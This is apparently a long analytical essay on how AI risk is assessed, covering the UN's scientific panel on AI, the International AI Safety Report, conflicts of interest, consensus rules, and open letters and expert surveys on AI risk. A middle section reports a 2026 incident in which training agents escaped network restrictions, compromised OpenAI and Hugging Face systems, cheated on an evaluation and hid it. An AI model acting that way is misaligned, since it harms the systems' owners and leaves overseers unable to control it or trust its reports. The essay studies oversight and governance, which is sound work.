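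The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. Euronews (2026) reported that the American representative called the panel an overreach and said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel has no power to dictate, since the Assembly told it to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". The United States seems to object to any UN involvement, and better science is unlikely to remove that objection.

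The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, from May 2025, covers much less. Singapore's government brought together about 100 people from universities, AI companies and government institutes, including some from both the United States and China. A small committee drafted the text and revised it after the participants commented. It lists research problems, such as how to measure risks, how to build systems that behave as intended, and how to keep control of them after release. The participants didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, because someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely and someone who expects one can both want better tests. Bommasani thought AI researchers could agree on what to measure for the same reason.

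The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel that helps enforce it. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts, who can send its AI Office a formal alert if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. They must be independent of AI developers, and their declarations of interests must be public. They mainly advise a regulator, so they don't write a regular public synthesis as the other two bodies do.

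Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped organise the Singapore Consensus, so matching warnings in all three do not amount to three independent findings.

### Six questions for two assessments

| Question | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| What was asked? | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | The opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
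| What evidence? | Existing research | Existing research |
| Who judged? | Over 100 experts under one chair, with advisers from governments | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
| How did they agree? | The chair has the final say | "Broad consensus", with no published threshold |
| How do they report doubt? | The rules call for disagreements to be explained and allow dissents | The panel says it documents disagreements, but has published no rule on how |
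| How do they revise? | Two editions about a year apart, with short updates between | A report every year, with briefs between |

The UN panel's question is so broad that its choice of topics matters a lot. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain that the panel emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and covers the harms of existing systems in less depth. They think this reflects the research interests of some prominent members.

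The contents page only partly supports this complaint. The chapters on human rights, democracy, culture and children take up about five pages, and the one on security and the environment about three. At least three of the eight headline findings concern unequal access to AI or its control by a few countries and companies. The economy may be the most neglected subject, with a chapter about a page long. But the panel's web page for the report says the "central warning" is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, so people who read only the publicity will see the emphasis described in the complaint. Tucker and colleagues are also right that the panel hasn't explained how it chose and ranked its topics.

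### Evidence from the companies

Both groups of experts review other people's research, much of it produced by AI companies. The UN panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on the same kind of evidence, and that the panel doesn't say how it corrects for this.

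One of their examples is the panel's statement that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. That range is wider than it sounds, because over two years task length would grow about elevenfold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. The panel attributes the estimate to a single study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models but doesn't build them. Tucker and colleagues call some of the panel's evidence "developer-adjacent", which seems a little harsh for METR, though it depends on developers for early access to models.

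It is also hard to tell which way company evidence would bias an assessment. Cigarette makers gained by making their product look harmless, but an AI company gains from looking powerful as well as from looking safe. It may therefore understate a hazard or overstate an ability, and even an embarrassing failure can make its model look advanced. Readers can't correct for this by adjusting every risk in the same direction. The panel could help by stating, for each main finding, who produced the evidence and whether anyone outside the company had repeated the test.

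### Members' interests

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* shows that these are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. Another member is a managing director at Sberbank, the Russian state-controlled bank, and several more have founded technology companies. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine, which abstained in the vote on the members, was worried about a conflict of interest involving the Russian nominee. No member's biography lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

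The four company researchers on the panel can't outvote the other 36 members, but the panel hasn't said whether it decides by vote. If it needs everyone's agreement, one member can hold out until a sentence is weakened. One reason to accept that risk is that company researchers know a lot about AI that nobody has published, but the EU required its experts to be independent of developers.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* responds to worries about bias by saying that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. That is true, but it doesn't let outsiders check for conflicts. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose their interests when nominated and to keep the information up to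 date, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. The same resolution does ask for donations to be public.

Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations of interest for the UN panel, and no amounts or conditions for the donations. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Among other bodies, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and to have a committee that can exclude members from discussions in which they have a stake.

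The dispute became more serious in September 2026, when Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties can range from a small research grant years ago to a current salary, and published declarations would show which these were. Without them, the panel has to ask its critics to trust its independence, which is what they doubt most. Secrecy about Peter Daszak's interest similarly damaged trust in the *Lancet* letter on the origin of COVID-19, whether or not the letter was right.

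The critics have connections too. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and *Tech Policy Press*, which published the criticism, has received money from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear beneath the article.

Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they say it is unclear whether governments can filter the panel's findings. The resolution gives governments no power to approve the report, and the panel says its findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". Governments do have some indirect influence over the panel. Its money comes from voluntary donations, and the General Assembly can decide whether to continue it when reviewing the UN's digital policies in a session that starts in 2027. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, though Oweke says member states hadn't wanted it to have that job. The panel says the staff who help with drafting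 are accountable to its members on questions of substance.

### Agreement without a rule

The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say, so the writers don't have to weaken a disputed sentence until everyone accepts it. Under the report's rules, summarised in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the writers are also expected to explain where and why experts disagree, and they may note dissenting views. The January 2025 edition did this for the danger that people might lose control of AI, reporting that some experts thought it implausible within the next several years, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be so great.

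That is far more useful than a vague sentence that all three groups could accept. Numbers would have made it better still, because a minister who reads it can't tell whether "some" means 5% of experts or half of them, or whether "modest" means one chance in 10 or one in 500.

The UN panel started with fewer rules than the IPCC, whose member governments decide its procedures together. Oweke says the UN panel's negotiators couldn't agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution, so its co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write the rules themselves. They also had to produce a report within about three months of the first meeting, using one three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. They left wider consultation with outside experts until afterwards.

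Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and to set out competing views where members differ. They slightly overstate their case by quoting the panel's disclaimer as saying that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote only that no member is *expected* to, so 39 of them could endorse everything. That uncertainty supports Tucker and colleagues' main complaint. The disclaimer also describes "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

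Tucker and colleagues also want calibrated language about confidence, like the IPCC's. In the executive summary, the panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it attaches no probability, date or level of confidence to this. As a result, almost everyone could agree with the sentence, whether they think the chance is one in a thousand or one in three.

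The panel could rate the strength of the evidence for each risk without giving a probability, which may be too much to ask when, as it later wrote, no reliable estimate exists. It could say that the evidence for AI-generated sexual abuse material is robust, and that the evidence about a severe loss of control is limited and disputed. It could also ask its 40 members to write down their own estimates in private and then publish the spread. These would not be a reliable forecast, since many members work on subjects such as health or language, but they would show readers the range of views behind the phrase "broad consensus".

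### The brief on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had its first chance to respond quickly in the summer of 2026. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around restrictions on their network access, then compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cheated on an evaluation and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. On 21 September the panel published a thematic brief about the incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

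The panel drew on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio says researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead there:

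- a goal that conflicts with what people intended
- the ability to pursue that goal
- an environment that allows it.

In his view all three came together that summer, and outside a laboratory.

The panel offered two interpretations of the incident. Its "default interpretation" was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, a safeguard that works today may fail once an agent can understand it and plan around it.

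The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, and it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. This was sound. The British government did not take the same care when it repeatedly said there was no evidence BSE could infect people. The panel also made no recommendations, but described practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as reporting incidents and having outsiders investigate them, as options for governments to consider.

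The press release was less restrained, with its claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A brief built around one incident is weak support for that conclusion. Estimating how often such incidents happen would require knowing how many agents ran under similar conditions without trouble. The panel acknowledged part of this problem when it noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

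Such briefs also get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke had pointed out in June. The panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version" and said it would post updates at the same address and list the earlier versions. Less scrutiny seems acceptable in exchange for an answer within about two months, as long as readers notice the label. World leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly that week, and many of them probably saw only the press release.

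Critics objected more to the framing than to the facts. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. The agents had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so a harmful shortcut was the logical route. On this view, security and oversight failed, and the law already provides a remedy by making companies pay for the damage they cause. The panel did discuss liability, but stressed how hard it would be to prove causation or define reasonable care for advanced AI.

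Salvaggio (2026) had made a related complaint in July, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*. He argued that the panel's definition of AI as machine systems that perceive, learn and act leaves out the people who design and train them. He thought this undercut a sensible later passage in the report that traces harm mainly to "design and deployment decisions".

The two accounts of the incident are compatible. OpenAI chose the goals, the training and the restrictions, so it can be responsible for the result even if the agents behaved in ways its staff didn't want or expect. Bengio's third condition, an environment that allows the behaviour, is largely about what a company does. The emphasis still matters for policy, because ordinary rules and lawsuits might be enough if the main cause was poor security. But if training produces agents that look for ways around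 their safeguards, better security would help for a while without removing the cause. One incident isn't enough to tell which is right. It would be more informative to see whether similar behaviour appears in companies with stronger security.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of treating agents' written notes as if they revealed the workings of a human-like mind. The panel had cautioned that words such as "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but elsewhere in the brief it said that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the good of the group. That wording does go beyond describing behaviour. But Tucker and colleagues then assert that such notes reflect only what text is plausible given the training data and the context. Researchers disagree about how far a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its actions, so the critics,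 too, present a disputed claim as settled.

### Scoring the January 2025 report

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report is now nearly two years old, so some of its statements can be checked.

| Statement in January 2025 | What was known by late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Most experts agreed that AI could not yet carry out long projects by itself, such as several days of programming | Agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more | Right at the time, now out of date |
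| Letting models compute for longer on each problem might overcome earlier limits, so progress might stay fast or speed up | The UN panel reports accelerating capabilities and names this method as one of the causes | Right |
| If trends continued, some models would be trained by the end of 2026 with about 100 times the computing power of the largest in 2023 | The leading developers no longer publish the figure | Plausible, but outsiders can't check it |
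| AI did not yet have the abilities needed for a loss of control, and experts disagreed about the next several years | Agents broke out of their restrictions in 2026, and people stopped them | Consistent so far, but hard to prove wrong |

The statement about long projects was correct when it was made, but it quickly became outdated. An official who relied on it in late 2026 would have been badly misinformed. By contrast, the main finding of the 1964 report on smoking is still true.

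The forecast about computing power is the most precise of the four. It roughly extended the existing trend, since fourfold annual growth compounds to 64-fold in three years and 256-fold in four. It was also conditional, so it would not have been wrong if companies had run short of money or chips. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand the figure from developers, so a regulator may be able to check this forecast even if the public can't.

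Four statements are far too few to measure calibration, and a different four might give a different impression. Many of the report's other claims could not be scored. *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* (Milmo, 2025), a summary for *The Guardian*, includes the claim that the effect on jobs "will likely be profound". This claim has no date or measure, so a rise in unemployment of two percentage points could count for or against it. The report also said that experts variously thought capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and one of those views was bound to be right.

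The second edition found that AI had improved faster than many experts had anticipated. If the first edition had recorded how many experts expected each rate of progress, readers could now tell how far off the experts were and which of them had judged the pace best. Both bodies could fix this with little effort by including in each report ten or twenty dated forecasts, with probabilities, that can be checked before the next edition.

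### Should AI have its own IPCC?

The IPCC is best known for having governments approve its summary line by line. Governments deliberately left this step out of the UN panel, which people often describe as an IPCC for AI. The International AI Safety Report also borrowed from the IPCC's practice without including that step.

The choice was contentious. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel so they could give it guidance on administration and governance. It also wanted them to have a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. While the talks were under way, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would review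 and approve the report, by a two-thirds vote if it couldn't reach consensus.

The case for having governments approve the text is that they then find it hard to disown the findings. Oil exporters accepted in 1995 that humans had a discernible influence on the climate, so they could hardly dismiss that finding as foreign propaganda afterwards. Most countries have no leading AI company and few people who can assess the most advanced models, so they have to rely on other people's assessments. They may be more willing to trust an assessment if their own officials have questioned its authors and agreed to the wording.

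Government approval would cause more problems for AI than for climate, mainly because of the time it takes. An IPCC cycle lasts six to seven years. The software tasks that AI can complete become three to eight times as long in a year, at the rate of progress the UN panel reports. If governments spent an extra year negotiating a summary, it could describe systems that nobody uses any more. Approval by consensus would also give a veto to the United States, which voted against the panel's members, and to China, home to most of the other leading developers. The two-thirds vote that Morse and colleagues proposed would remove the veto, but the outvoted governments, which might well be the ones that matter most, could then disown the result.

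Leaving governments out doesn't guarantee good science either. The IPCC's long cycle gives outside experts and officials time to review several drafts. The UN panel gave up this protection along with line-by-line government approval, but it could restore much of that protection without giving any government a say over the conclusions. It could take open comments for four weeks before each annual report and publish its replies, which would delay the findings very little.

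AI assessments could take a middle course, as the ozone assessments did. European governments found the 1985 ozone assessment hard to dismiss because their own officials had helped to sponsor it, though nobody asked them to approve each sentence. For AI, governments could help to choose the questions, nominate reviewers and have a right to written answers, while the scientists kept control of the text. The General Assembly has already made a small start by inviting the co-chairs to hear governments' views up to twice a year. This approach would bind governments less firmly than line-by-line approval does, but it would suit a subject in which a finding can go out of date before delegates agree on its wording.

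The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is due in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report*. That gives its members a few months to publish their rules and interests before governments decide whether to continue the panel.

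## How much weight do signed statements and surveys of AI experts deserve?

The UN panel hasn't published its members' individual views on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Politicians and journalists mostly rely on open letters and surveys to find out how worried AI experts are. These take less time to produce than an assessment but go through much less checking.

### The main statements

Four signed statements from 2023 and 2025 drew the most attention:

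| Date | Who signed | What they called for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and eventually more than 30,000 others | AI laboratories should stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months |
| May 2023 | Bengio, the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war |
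| September 2025 | More than 200 prominent people, including Bengio, Hinton and ten Nobel laureates | Governments should agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines" that AI must never cross |
| October 2025 | Bengio, Hinton, Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and many others | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support |

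No company paused in 2023. The October 2025 statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting a ban but gives no way to measure it. Under Vickers's 95% standard, the ban could last for decades.

In 2026, large numbers of people inside AI companies began to sign statements. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, has 1,171 signatories who work at leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the count had passed 1,200 a day after the statement was published. The signatories warned that AI development might speed up "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require,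 but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

Teachers' and actors' unions, Christian leaders and AI safety campaigners endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. It is better evidence of broad political support than of expert agreement. According to Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026), Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors. In November the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), less than four months after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the July statement.

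### What a signature shows

A long list of names is good evidence that many people share a concern and will say so publicly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Each company is afraid to slow down alone, so they all benefit from learning that people at rival firms want the option too.

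You can't tell from a signature how likely the signatory thinks the risk is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign the statement of May 2023, yet want very different laws. You also can't tell why they signed. *Pacing the Frontier* has only 76 personal comments, and they differ a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that the world is racing towards an intelligence explosion, which he compares to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google writes more cautiously that *if* AI will change the world as much as electricity did, people should be deliberate about how they introduce it.

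The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people saw a statement and declined to sign. The signatures are not independent either. Bengio signed all four statements in the table and joined the September warning, so those five texts are not five separate judgements. An OpenAI researcher who signed in July was agreeing with the company's chief scientist and chief research officer, which made signing easy and may have made refusing awkward.

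Letters are least reliable when they describe what experts in general believe. The November statement uses the words "Experts agree" about the dangers of racing to build AI that can improve itself. But *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities, found them divided about the risks, the timing and whether an intelligence explosion is possible. The interviewers chose people with varied opinions, so their sample can't show how common each opinion is, but it shows that experts disagree. The signatories of the November statement, like those of the *Lancet* letter on the origin of COVID-19, declared a consensus they had not measured.

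### Who answers a survey, and what it asks

A survey can include people who would never sign a letter, and it can collect numerical estimates. For the best-known one, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and published the results in January 2024. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. People still quote that figure, but AI has changed so much since then that the results are now mainly of historical interest.

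AI Impacts invited everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and about 15% responded. Depending on the question, at least 38% of respondents put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but having thousands of responses doesn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the people who didn't answer.

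In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, a researcher who ignored an invitation to take the survey guesses that such surveys attract junior people and people keen to be heard. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyse the risk carefully. Both criticisms are reasonable, but neither shows whether the 5% estimate is too high or too low.

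The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment from any future advance in AI, and others only about cases where people lose control of AI. The median was 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one. The second figure should not be higher, because losing control is only one way AI could cause either outcome. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they would be able to do every job. The median date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for jobs, although jobs are made up of tasks.

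AI Impacts deserves credit for making these problems visible. It explains in its FAQ on the survey's methods that it keeps asking similar questions in several ways because the wording changed the answers in earlier rounds.

The format of a question can change people's answers enormously when probabilities are small. In a 2023 survey, members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Among those who answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about one in 15 million. Many people don't have a number in mind before someone asks for one, and they infer from the format what size of answer is normal.

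Researchers can also survey experts without asking for probabilities. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on a survey in which more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries said what worried them most about AI. It concludes that existential threat was not their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts result, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about false information or surveillance, which are already here.

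*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey that asked AI researchers about policy. More than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Their answers aren't estimates of risk either. Some may want to slow down because they think catastrophe is likely, and others because they think it is unlikely but that little would be lost by waiting.

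*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes an attempt to get more careful answers. The panel, known as LEAP, has 339 experts who regularly answer new questions and explain their reasoning in writing. In the first three rounds, they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on world politics. This design answers much of Dietterich's objection, although careful answers can still be wrong.

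### What a median can hide

In May and June 2026, LEAP's members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years. They gave separate answers for a future in which AI stays a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

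| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert's estimate of the risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves, which a single figure for the whole century would not have shown.

A survey's median could also hide disagreement among the experts. Suppose all 100 members of one panel put the risk at 5%, while on another panel 40 members say 0.1%, 20 say 5% and 40 say 30%. The median is 5% on both panels, but the average on the divided panel is about 13%. A minister who hears "5%" from the divided panel would not know that 80 of its 100 members gave very different estimates.

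Real answers are at least as spread out. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, one participant in twenty put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 37% or more, and another one in twenty put it at about one in a million or less. In the AI Impacts survey, the average answer to the general question was about 16%, and the median was 5%. A costly safeguard might be worthwhile at 16% but not at 5%, so it matters which figure a journalist picks. Neither is the correct summary, because an average gives a lot of weight to a few people with extreme views, while a median would stay the same even if everyone above it doubled their estimate.

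### How well have experts predicted AI progress?

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
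|---|---|---|
| Scores on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Scores on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected machines to be removing 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did. The four results on AI are also weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because all four have much the same cause. Someone who misjudged the overall pace of AI would probably get all four wrong.

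Forecasts of AI progress on harder mathematics were also too slow. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. OpenAI released a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). A week earlier, forecasters had expected that proof around 2035, according to a comment by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

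Events with a 10% chance do happen, and this forecast depended partly on the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award. Many of the sceptical forecasters thought this made the early dates almost impossible whatever AI could do. Even so, a quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. They turned out to have a better idea of what was coming, but their view wasn't visible in the median.

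The tournament also produced some evidence in favour of surveys. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the existing trend, but the group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. An official choosing between a survey median and one famous scientist's prediction should usually prefer the median, although medians have underestimated how fast AI would progress.

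### Forecasters who still expect a long wait

Many people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* think AI is about to surpass them. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

LEAP's members expected a much longer wait when they answered in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' middle date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. These dates understate the expected wait because they leave out the chance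 that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%.

Zhao and the panel differ partly because they use different definitions, since "almost every metric of intelligence" is an easier standard than every office job in the economy. AI has also advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress may not carry over to work such as managing a hospital.

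But the panel's short-term forecasts give some reason to doubt its long-term ones. Members also predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited a new Anthropic model with 3.1 hours. The panel has been revising its views toward larger effects. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" by 2040, comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. They gave these answers before the autumn's mathematical proofs.

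### Predicting abilities and predicting harm

The tournament's most accurate forecasters of AI progress were about as worried about AI as the other participants, so their track record doesn't help settle how dangerous AI is. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

This was a weak test, because 38 questions are few and the groups differed little in skill. There are still good reasons to expect the two abilities to be separate. A forecaster who predicts test scores learns within a year or two whether the prediction was right, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so there is no record to learn from. Harm also depends on what people do. Some LEAP members thought that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. That is a prediction about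 politics, in which AI researchers have no special expertise.

The record on AI abilities is still relevant to the risk, because most experts think that rapid progress makes catastrophe more likely. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that LEAP's slow and rapid futures are the only two possible. An expert who gives the rapid future a 20% chance, and accepts the panel's median figures for each, should put the risk by 2100 at:

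(0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%) = 3.6%

If someone puts the risk at 10% with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, and the year's events raise their estimate of the chance of rapid progress to 60%, their overall estimate of the risk becomes 6.8%. By their own reasoning, people who have underestimated AI's abilities have therefore probably underestimated its risks too, though nobody has tested whether the 10% and 2% are right.

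### Who gains from alarm, and who gains from doubt?

Some critics suspect that AI companies exaggerate the danger. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which could attract investors and customers. Strict rules would also be easier for large companies to afford than for small ones. Two months after *Pacing the Frontier*, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported experts' doubts about the companies' calls to slow down and China's description of the campaign as a "Cold War tactic". China's suspicion is understandable because the signatories asked the US government to support tools that could limit everyone's progress, and most of the leading companies are American.

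These motives are plausible, but they can't explain all the warnings. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. Telling the public that a product might kill everyone also invites regulation and lawsuits, so it is unlikely to be meant as advertising. But a company can still gain by talking about a distant risk of extinction if that draws attention away from the harm its current products do.

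Tobacco executives sounded much less worried in public than in private. If AI companies are exaggerating the risk, their staff should sound more worried in public than in private. Internal documents would be the best way to check, but it would be quicker to survey employees anonymously and compare their answers with their leaders' public statements.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the opposite accusation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), that demands for more evidence before regulating AI resemble the delaying tactics of the tobacco and oil industries. They argue that if governments insist on a very high standard of proof, they will neglect the risks that are hardest to study, and that companies control much of the information such studies need. They therefore want the first regulations to produce evidence, for example by making developers document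 their systems and disclose risks.

The comparison with tobacco is only partly convincing. By the 1960s, cigarette companies were disputing a finding that several independent lines of evidence supported. No comparable evidence shows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so many of the people asking for more are right that it's missing. The markers of manufactured doubt can help identify who is sincere, especially whether critics change their minds when they get the evidence they asked for. The proposal for rules that would produce more evidence is stronger than the accusation of manufacturing doubt. Someone who sincerely thinks the evidence is too thin has good reason to support such rules, and outsiders have grounds to suspect a company that demands evidence while opposing them.

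### The September 2026 argument about "apocalyptic" rhetoric

In early September 2026, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic said that AI developers believed the technology would cause human extinction before 2030. Another Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

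Several members of the UN panel objected at an event in New York on 21 September. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Chen (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, also reports comments by the panel's two chairs, Maria Ressa and Bengio. Ressa complained that people had long treated AI either as the end of everything or as nothing to worry about. Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can reasonably infer, and said that experts disagree about the inferences.

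Barral works for a company that benefits if people stay calm about AI, though that doesn't make her wrong. These were also remarks by individual members, not a finding of the panel. In its own press release that day, the panel claimed that the traditional model of safeguards was "unravelling". Bengio's distinction is the most useful of the three comments because it also applies to reassuring claims. Three days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, had said that the chance of the world ending in 2030 was 0%.

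LEAP's results are evidence against both extremes. Even assuming rapid progress, its median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%. Most of these experts don't build AI for a living, so developers might be more pessimistic, but the claim that developers in general expect extinction by 2030 needs survey evidence. Huang's estimate of zero is harder to defend, because no argument about AI is secure enough to rule out error.

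### Can the experts speak freely?

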